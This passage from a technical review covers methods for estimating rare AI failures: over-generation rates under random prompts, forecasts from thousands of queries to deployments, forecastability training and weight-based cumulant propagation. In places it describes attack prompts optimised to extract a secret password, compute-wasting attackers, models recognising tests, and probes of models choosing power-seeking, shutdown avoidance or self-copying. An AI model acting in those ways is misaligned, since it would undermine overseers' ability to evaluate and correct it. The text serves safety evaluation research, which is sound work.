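| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% | 23% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 31% | 6.4% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 55% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.041% |
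| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.088% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

Eshra and colleagues say that RARETRAP can compute a probability with as few as 200 runs. It did so for 16 of the 40 estimates, all for events with a probability of at least 10%, by stopping after 200 random prompts, which is naive sampling. The other 24 estimates took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs. For OLMo-3-7B with its own embeddings, the thresholds rose from 479 tokens to 992 and then to 20,000, and the estimate of 0.39% took 2,800 runs. Naive sampling with 2,800 runs would produce about 11 responses that long, for an error of 30%. The error of the splitting estimate would be 14% if all its samples were independent. They are not, so its error is larger, and its advantage over naive sampling at this probability is small.

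It should grow for rarer events, but the evidence that the estimates are correct comes from the common ones. Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four settings, and the average was consistent with naive sampling in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities this comparison covers.

They also tested two proprietary models released in early 2026, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, had a 1.3% chance of producing 20,000 tokens. In nearly every such case, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the chance was 0.034% at a high reasoning setting, based on 3,700 runs. At a medium setting, the chance of reaching 6,000 tokens was 0.023%. However, a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts before Claude could answer them.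 If these estimates count blocked prompts as short responses, the rate among prompts that got through was nearly four times higher. The two companies' figures therefore reflect their complete services, including filters and settings.

The prompts are meaningless strings that mix characters from many scripts. Models often identified them as meaningless but still failed to stop. GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it was stuck, then repeated the same step until it reached the limit. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a sensible request for clarification, labelled it final, and kept revising it. In another response, it considered whether to mention that it could write about more than 370 different things. Raising the token limit only slightly reduced the probability of failing to stop. For the DeepSeek model, it fell from 16% at 20,000 tokens to 12% at 100,000, which suggests that responses that fail to stop usually continue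 to whatever limit the developer sets.

### What an artificial distribution says about real users

Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures and say they do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The estimate for GPT-5.4 therefore does not mean that one in 76 customers' questions will get a runaway response. The limit on how much a failure rate can grow when the input distribution changes does not usefully constrain the deployment rate either, because an ordinary question has almost no chance of appearing among strings of random tokens.

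The estimate applies at most to the small share of real messages that resemble the artificial ones, such as corrupted text pasted by accident. If one message in 100,000 is like this and the 1.3% rate applies to it, these messages would cause about 330 runaway responses a day at a volume of 2.5 billion messages a day. RARETRAP provides no evidence about how many runaway responses the other 99.999% of messages would cause, which could be none or a million.

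Even the 1.3% might not carry over to users' own garbled text, because the estimates depend heavily on how the nonsense is made, and the choices involved have nothing to do with how people use the models. Changing the surrogate raised the over-generation rate of Nemotron-Nano-9B from 0.93% to 55%. For Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, prompts of 20, 40 and 80 tokens gave rates of 1.0%, 0.39% and 0.086%. Eshra and colleagues also tried a simpler way of mapping z to tokens, which ignores how the embeddings are distributed. With Nemotron-Nano-9B as its own surrogate, this cut the median response length from the 20,003-token cap to 592 tokens.

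A fixed surrogate does allow a fair comparison between models on the same prompts, though the size of a difference may not hold for other prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar repetition rates, but with the other surrogate Nemotron's was seven times higher. The estimates also apply directly to an attacker who wants to waste a company's computing resources. The attacker could generate prompts in the same way, and the estimated probability would then be the success rate per attempt.

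OpenAI has tried the opposite approach, using a realistic distribution and no targeted search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the production system accurately.

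Outside researchers rarely have such data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, still far smaller than the differences between RARETRAP's surrogates.

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Random strings may well look like a test. In one response that Eshra and colleagues collected, Qwen3.5-9B guessed that the user was testing how it handled gibberish.

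However, replaying conversations is naive sampling, and Williams and colleagues note that a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. They suggest importance sampling, which here means sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling. Multilevel splitting would be harder because it needs to move from one conversation to similar ones, and a stored conversation doesn't come with any. One could instead train a language model to imitate users' messages and run Dorman and colleagues' random walk on the prompts, cutting each at a random point and generating a new ending. The result would then depend on how well the model imitates unusual messages, and LeBrun and colleagues found that language models tend to give rare text too little probability.

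## Forecasting from thousands of queries to billions

A failure too rare to appear when a developer replays real conversations may still be predictable. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast such failures from a few hundred or a few thousand test queries. They measure how close each query comes to producing the failure, then extrapolate from the queries that come closest.

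### Which queries carry the risk

The measure is the elicitation probability e(x), the chance that a sampled answer to query x shows the target behaviour. A test that asks each query once will usually record no failure for a query with an e(x) of 1% or for one with an e(x) of 10⁻¹². Their elicitation probabilities distinguish the two queries even when the test records no failures.

For a deployment of n queries, the researchers forecast three quantities:

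1. Worst-query risk is the largest e(x) among the n queries.
2. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose e(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
3. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − e(x₁))(1 − e(x₂))…(1 − e(xₙ)).

The largest values matter most because e(x) varies over many orders of magnitude. Suppose 999,999 queries each have an e(x) of 10⁻⁹ and one has an e(x) of 0.5. The expected number of failures is 0.501, and that one query accounts for 99.8% of it. A test of 1,000 of these queries would have a 0.1% chance of including it.

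Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high e(x), because many small risks added up. But all three quantities still depend on the upper tail of e(x). They describe this tail with a function Q(n), the value of e(x) that one query in n exceeds. For a deployment of a million queries they need Q(1,000,000), and a test of 1,000 queries is too small to measure it directly.

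### What extreme value theory says about maxima

Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, describes the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. The table gives examples of each family and, for each example, the value that one draw in n exceeds.

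| Distribution | Limit for the maximum | One in 1,000 | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Weibull | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Standard normal | Gumbel | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Gumbel | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto, with P(X > x) = x⁻³ | Fréchet | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The limit depends only on the tail of the distribution, which is why only the top observations are fitted. Using more observations would reduce the random error, but the extra ones would come from further down the distribution, where the tail's shape may not apply.

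Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the scale. For large x, the chance of exceeding x is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), so its logarithm is a straight line in x. One can fit the line to the highest test results and extend it.

They do not prove that language models have tails of this kind. They reason by analogy with training, where a model's average log loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a form of optimisation, so they expected a similar power law, which has to be tested by experiment.

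### The forecast step by step

With m test queries, the method works as follows.

1. Estimate e(x) for each query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of all queries that exceed the i-th highest as S = i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
5. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
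6. Convert back to a probability, Q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The conversion in step 2 is needed because a rising straight line would eventually give a probability above 1. The score has no upper limit, so the line can keep rising without producing an impossible forecast. The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a highest e(x) of 10⁻³ and a tenth-highest of 10⁻⁵, with the other eight on the line between them. The two scores are −1.93 and −2.44, and the values of ln S are −6.91 and −4.61. The line through them has a = −4.51 and b = −15.62. For a million queries, ln n is 13.82, so

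ψ = −(13.82 − 15.62)/(−4.51) = −0.40,

which converts to a probability of 22%.

Writing each probability as 10 to the power of −d is a quick way to see the power law. Between one query in 100 and one in 1,000, d falls from 5 to 3, so under this law every tenfold increase in queries multiplies d by 0.6.

| One query in | d | e(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% (observed) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (observed) |
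| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.14 | 72% |

The same line gives the other two quantities. About one query in 32 million should have an e(x) above 50%. If the model answers a million queries once each, the expected number of failures is about nine, so at least one is almost certain. Yet asking the ten riskiest test queries once each would have had only a 0.2% chance of producing a failure.

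### Tests on Claude models

The main experiments concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit such instructions. Jones and colleagues divided the queries into small test sets and large simulated deployments, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

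Measuring e(x) by repeated sampling would have required a huge number of answers, so the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, or of a keyword within that sentence, from the model's token probabilities. This calculation is exact and takes a single run, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, they report 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so misses could be very large, although most of the probabilities involved were tiny. They also forecast aggregate risk from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, building the largest deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same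 100,000 queries.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku addressed the real question more directly. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted an answer as harmful if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for reusing the highest value from the test. When e(x) stayed below 50% throughout the test but exceeded 50% in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

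They also tested whether ordinary developer instructions could lead a model to make misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice. The model then answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here e(x) was the probability of choosing the misaligned option. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its actions in open-ended work.

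### The top ten queries against the whole sample

Jones and colleagues compared their method with fitting a single normal distribution to all the test queries, using the mean and standard deviation of every ψ in the test. The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, so 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve through all queries |
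|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous instructions: behaviour frequency | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous instructions: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk, one question | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk, ten questions combined | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The normal curve usually underestimated the worst-query risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. It did so 72% of the time for dangerous instructions, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. For single questions about misaligned choices, the figures were roughly 90% and 24%.

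The gap is largest for behaviour frequency because a modest error in the scores causes a large error in the forecast of how often queries reach a threshold. In the worked example, lowering every score on the line by 0.5 would reduce the worst-query forecast for a million queries from 22% to 9%, but it would reduce the forecast frequency of queries above 50% by a factor of more than nine.

As the tests grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the normal curve's typical error in forecasting the frequency of dangerous instructions rose from a factor of about 2,000 to 11,000, while the top-ten method's error fell from a factor of 6.9 to 5.8. Part of the rise occurred because the researchers only forecast behaviours too rare to be expected in the test, so larger tests left rarer behaviours to forecast. The top-ten method improved even though it faced the same harder cases. Most of the added queries were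 ordinary, so they made the mean and standard deviation more precise without correcting the assumed shape of the tail.

This is direct evidence that a curve fitted to the body can be wrong about the tail by a factor of thousands. It concerns only one curve, though, and a more flexible one might have done better. By one measure, the normal curve was slightly better than the top-ten method. For the ten combined questions, its forecasts of worst-query risk differed from the truth by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.073.

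### When the visible tail misleads

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the straight line's error into three parts.

The first is random error in the top ten, which exists even if the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query, but its true rank varies, and on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. This distorts the line, so the forecasts tend to be too high. For a thousandfold extrapolation, the average excess is about 41% of the true rise in the score. If the true one-in-a-million value in the worked example were 22%, the average forecast score would correspond to about 45%. This fits Jones and colleagues' observation that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, more so for longer extrapolations. Estimating the ranks differently can remove the average excess but not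 the random variation in the forecasts.

The second is curvature. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail is approximately straight only over a short range. A line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values predicts 5.4 for one in a million and 7.7 for one in a billion, but the true values are 4.8 and 6.0. A tail that is heavier than exponential bends the other way, so the forecast is too low.

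The third part arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If this kind makes up a share s of all queries, the chance that a test of m queries misses it and a deployment of n includes it is

(1 − s)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

If one query in 100,000 is of a rare type, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of that type, while a deployment of a million would contain about ten. If the model fails on these queries 90% of the time, the worst-query risk in deployment is at least 90%, whatever the ten highest test scores imply. A more sophisticated forecasting method would not help if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

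Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat that carried a toxicity label. The score was based on the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a line fitted to the top 50 of 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

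The two papers used different models, prompts and target behaviours, so the WildChat result does not contradict the earlier successes. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a given substance with one model and one set of instructions. Such queries are more alike than real users' messages, so a deployment is less likely to contain a kind of query missing from the test.

### Training a model to be forecastable

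Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

A model could make its forecasts more accurate by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk on ordinary inputs will raise the forecast line closer to the worst cases. In a trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses each score's training signal only when following it would lower that score.

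They tested the method in two artificial settings where the original forecast was usually too low. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than 6 when the model was trained simply to lower the risk.

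In the second setting, an agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Training for forecastability reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to earn more reward. After a further correction fitted to each model's past forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold for forecastability training and 26-fold for reward training.

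These gains do not necessarily mean that the tail became straighter, because any method that squeezes the riskiest scores closer together leaves less to predict and so reduces the forecast error. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this in a harder version of the password game, the main method's improvement disappeared. A gentler version of the method, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the error by a factor of 4.4 without the adjustment and 3.5 with it. On the WildChat prompts, it reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of new prompts.

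A model with lower and more closely grouped risks is still an improvement, and the main method lowered the highest password-leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. But the training needs scores from large simulated deployments. The researchers also tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training, so the results offer little assurance about kinds that nobody thought to include.

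### Forecasts for unseen questions without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues forecast worst-case risk more simply. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They took their importance-sampling estimates for the reworded harmful requests, 7,725 in total, used a random 30% of them to estimate F, and compared the formula's results with the other 70%. The forecasts were close at several thresholds.

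Suppose 5 of about 2,300 test queries exceed a threshold of 10%. The formula gives an 89% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. However, F is 1 for any threshold above the highest test value, so the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding that threshold, even in a billion queries.

The split also made the test easier than it may appear. With 25 rewordings per request and 30% of all rewordings in the test set, almost every request had rewordings on both sides of the split. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful given how much the wording matters. Testing whether it can also predict the risk from new requests would require keeping all the rewordings of a request on the same side.

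Angell and colleagues say their estimates also predict average harm on unseen queries. The natural forecast is the average e(x) in the test set, but a few risky queries may account for most of that average, and a small test set can easily miss them.

They also suggest using their estimates in the method of Jones and colleagues, in place of the probability of one fixed sentence. This would address a weakness, but errors in the estimates would matter more there, because the method selects the highest values. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an e(x) of 0.1%, and a tester samples 100 answers to each. About five queries will produce two or more failures, and another 90 will produce one. The top ten will have estimates of 1% or 2%, and the line through them will rise even though every query has the same e(x).

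Parulekar and Liu similarly propose using their splitting method, GA-AMLS, to estimate elicitation probabilities. They tested it on estimating how often random inputs lead to a certain token, so someone would first have to adapt it to estimate how often one query leads to a harmful answer.

### Real users and attackers

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the test queries, but real queries are often copies of one another. If a million queries consist of 10,000 prompts that users each send 100 times, the worst-query risk is what we would expect from 10,000 draws, so a forecast for a million will be too high. Failures will also come in clusters, because a prompt that causes a failure for one user may do so for many of the people who copy it. If the ten riskiest test queries are rewordings of one request, the slope of the line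 reflects differences in wording and may have little to do with how risk varies across requests.

A change in the distribution can be more serious. Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts for the password game only from the mildest family of attacks and their deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error of the untrained model rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Training on the same mismatch largely corrected the error but required examples from the deployment distribution. They also prove that two distributions with arbitrarily small KL divergence can have worst cases that differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

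Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. A developer could update the line as real queries arrive and check whether the highest values are rising faster than expected. This would reveal a gradual change, but a sudden one might cause a failure before the developer had updated the forecast.

The forecasts apply to an attacker who follows a fixed procedure, because a tester can sample from that procedure too. Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to decide whether a red team should generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, while always picking the option that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the risks reached by the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79%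 of the time.

An attacker who learns from the model's answers bases each attempt on the most successful earlier ones, so the queries do not come from a fixed distribution. A few hundred attempts may reach a query that random sampling would not produce in a billion draws. For such an attacker, the number of queries is a poor measure of how far into the tail the search has gone.

Extrapolating from thousands of queries to billions is also untested. The experiments extrapolated by up to about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to such deployments, since the line only has to continue a little further on a logarithmic plot. But any curvature in the line could cause a larger error over that distance, and queries too rare to appear in any of their experiments could determine the result.

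## Estimating tails from a network's weights, without running it

Better extrapolation cannot recover a kind of input that is missing from the test. But a network's weights determine its output on every possible input, including those nobody has tried, so ARC wants to calculate failure probabilities from the weights themselves. So far it has done this mainly for simple networks with random weights, which perform no useful task. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the method and test it on rare events. (This is Wilson Wu. Gabriel Wu ran the rare-token experiment with Hilton.)

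### The network and the task

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It takes a list of numbers and alternates two steps. The first multiplies the list by a table of weights, so that each new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The second applies an activation function to each number separately. Here the activation function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with four hidden layers computes

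M(x) = W₅ ReLU(W₄ ReLU(W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)))),

where W₁ to W₅ are the tables of weights. The width n is the number of units in each layer, where a unit is one position in the list. At width 256, each table contains 65,536 weights, which the researchers draw independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The input is a list of 256 independent standard normal numbers.

The task is to use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over all inputs. This includes estimating probabilities, because if the last activation function returns 1 when its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, the network's average output is the probability of exceeding the threshold.

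### Cumulants

The method, called cumulant propagation, calculates how the distribution of the numbers changes from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third cumulant of a variable X with mean μ is the average of (X − μ)³, which is positive if the upper tail is longer than the lower one. Joint third-order cumulants measure how three variables vary together beyond what their covariances show.

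All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution. A list of cumulants therefore describes a distribution as a normal curve plus a series of corrections.

### One unit by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units in its first layer:

A = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂
B = −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Each unit has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance between the two units is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28. Both units are exactly normal because sums of independent normal variables are normal.

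The next step applies ReLU. If a unit is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then after ReLU

mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)
mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

where Φ(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below u, and φ(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at u. For unit A, the mean is 0.399 and the mean square is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The mean cube is 0.798, which gives a third cumulant of

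0.798 − 3(0.399)(0.5) + 2(0.399)³ = 0.326.

The output is exactly zero half the time and otherwise follows the upper half of a bell curve, so it is no longer normal.

Wu and colleagues approximate the new covariance by multiplying the old one by a factor for each unit, which for ReLU is the chance that the unit is positive. Both chances here are one half, so the approximate covariance is 0.28 × ½ × ½ = 0.070. The exact value is 0.076.

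The approximation is good when the covariance is small, as it is for most pairs of units in a wide random network. It would be poor for a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself. For unit A, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, so the method calculates variances exactly. When the researchers removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method performed worse than sampling.

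If a unit in the next layer adds the two outputs, its mean is 0.399 + 0.399 = 0.798 and its variance is 0.341 + 0.341 + 2(0.070) = 0.822.

### Through the whole network

The full method repeats these calculations for every unit:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. All means are 0, all variances are 1, and everything else is 0.
2. Calculate the effect of the weights. This step is exact for cumulants of every order.
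3. Calculate the effect of the activation function. For each unit, this uses a polynomial that approximates the function well for a normal variable with the unit's mean and variance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and read off the mean of the output.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. A layer of width 256 has 256 means, about 33,000 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the third and higher orders, which reduces the computation by a factor roughly equal to the width.

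In networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the mean squared error provably shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. If the required error is small enough, the compressed method is faster than naive sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but experiments with ReLU showed the same dependence on width. At width 256, with the same amount of computation, the compressed versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with four.

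### The rare-event test

For the rare-event test, the researchers used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a check for values above 3. The units have different averages, so this one threshold produces a wide range of probabilities. In the fourth layer of a wide random network, a typical unit has a standard deviation of about 0.89. Its chance of exceeding 3 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ if its average is 0, and about 3 × 10⁻⁶ if its average is −1.

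They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as running the network on N = 5,695 random inputs. The table lists the methods they compared, from best to worst at estimating probabilities below 1/N (about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴).

| Method | How it estimates the probability |
|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | Calculates the mean, variance and third cumulant from the weights |
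| Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | Estimates the same three quantities from random runs |
| Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | Estimates the mean and variance from random runs and assumes a normal curve |
| Zero | Always answers 0 |
| Naive sampling | Counts how often the value exceeds 3 |

For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Naive sampling would need about 6 million runs to match this, over 1,000 times the budget. Cumulant propagation still beat all the other methods down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For small enough probabilities, no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

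Naive sampling came last because its relative error grows as the event gets rarer. With N samples and a true probability p, the error is about 1/√(Np), which is 100% at p = 1/N and 1,000% when p is 100 times lower. At that lower probability, a single hit gives an estimate 100 times too high. Always answering zero has an error of exactly 100%.

Gaussian extrapolation did about as well with a sampled mean and variance as with calculated ones, so most of its error came from assuming a normal curve. Adding a sampled third cumulant improved the estimates, and calculating that cumulant from the weights improved them further.

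The error measure penalises underestimates only lightly. It is the root mean square error divided by the root mean square probability, for groups of cases whose probabilities lie within a factor of ten of one another. An estimate 1,000 times too low has an error of 99.9%, slightly better than the 100% for an estimate of zero. An error below 30% requires most of the larger probabilities in a group to be nearly right, but beating the baselines at 2 × 10⁻⁸ may be much weaker evidence of accuracy. The comparison also leaves out importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which can do far better than naive sampling at such probabilities.

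### Why a normal curve is a good starting point here

In earlier sections, normal curves fit the tails of language models' logits and of elicitation probabilities badly. They work better here because each unit in a wide random network sums hundreds of small contributions with random weights. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to normal even if the contributions are not.

Skewness is the third cumulant of a variable scaled to have variance 1. For unit A after ReLU, it is 1.64. Suppose a unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of 256 independent outputs with this same distribution. If all the weights are equal, the skewness of the sum is 1.64/16, or about 0.10. If the weights have equal size but random signs, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the skewness is typically about 0.006. Real units are not quite independent, which adds further terms, but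 these also shrink as the width grows.

Small departures from the normal curve still matter in the tail. For a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and skewness s, the main correction is

P(X > t) ≈ 1 − Φ(t) + (s/6)(t² − 1)φ(t).

The table applies this to a gamma distribution, a standard lopsided curve, scaled to have a skewness of 0.1.

| Threshold t | Exact probability | Normal curve | With the correction |
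|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0013 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The correction removes nearly all the error at 3, but at 6 the estimate is still too low by a factor of four. Higher-order cumulants have more influence further into the tail, so a method that stops at the third order must eventually fail. This fits the rare-event test, where the advantage of cumulant propagation faded at very low probabilities.

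Cumulant propagation also becomes less accurate with depth, because each layer adds approximation error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. The error of naive sampling does not grow with depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, cumulant propagation was already less accurate than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It also often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised their code.

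### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better methods. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each unit in its last layer. The contest tested whether reading the weights can beat sampling in deeper networks, though it did not test rare events. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but AIcrowd said it expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

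The first phase did not support this. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For example, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, chosen so that averaging a simple polynomial over them gives its exact mean. On 50 public test networks, this entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling.

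The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of width 256, a difficult shape for cumulant propagation. For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make such methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which is also the ratio in the rare-event test. If the conjectured formula holds, the change would make the mean squared error of third-order cumulant propagation about 500 times smaller. The computing budget in each phase was equivalent to roughly 65,000 runs of the network.

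Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. No final results were readily available by early December. Besides the prizes for the best scores, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe prizes for the ideas that most improve understanding of the problem, with a preference for mechanistic methods.

### What training changes

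Training adjusts the weights together, so they no longer behave like independent random draws. In the example with 256 contributions, random signs gave a skewness of about 0.006. If training made all the signs the same, the skewness would rise to 0.10. Training can also create dependence that involves many units at once. In the earlier example, three conditions were independent in every pair, and their dependence could only be detected with a third-order cumulant. A trained network could contain a similar pattern among ten units.

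A layer of width 256 has about 4 × 10¹⁷ tenth-order cumulants, far too many to calculate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which ones matter and updating it after every training step. The advice might describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights. The estimator would then treat the trained network as a typical sample from that process, much as it now treats a random network as a typical sample of independent weights.

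Nobody yet knows how to write such advice for a realistic network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, says that the organisation does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has come closest with networks that have one very wide hidden layer and in which training changes only the last set of weights. It reported substantial but incomplete progress on these in 2025.

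### The matching sampling principle

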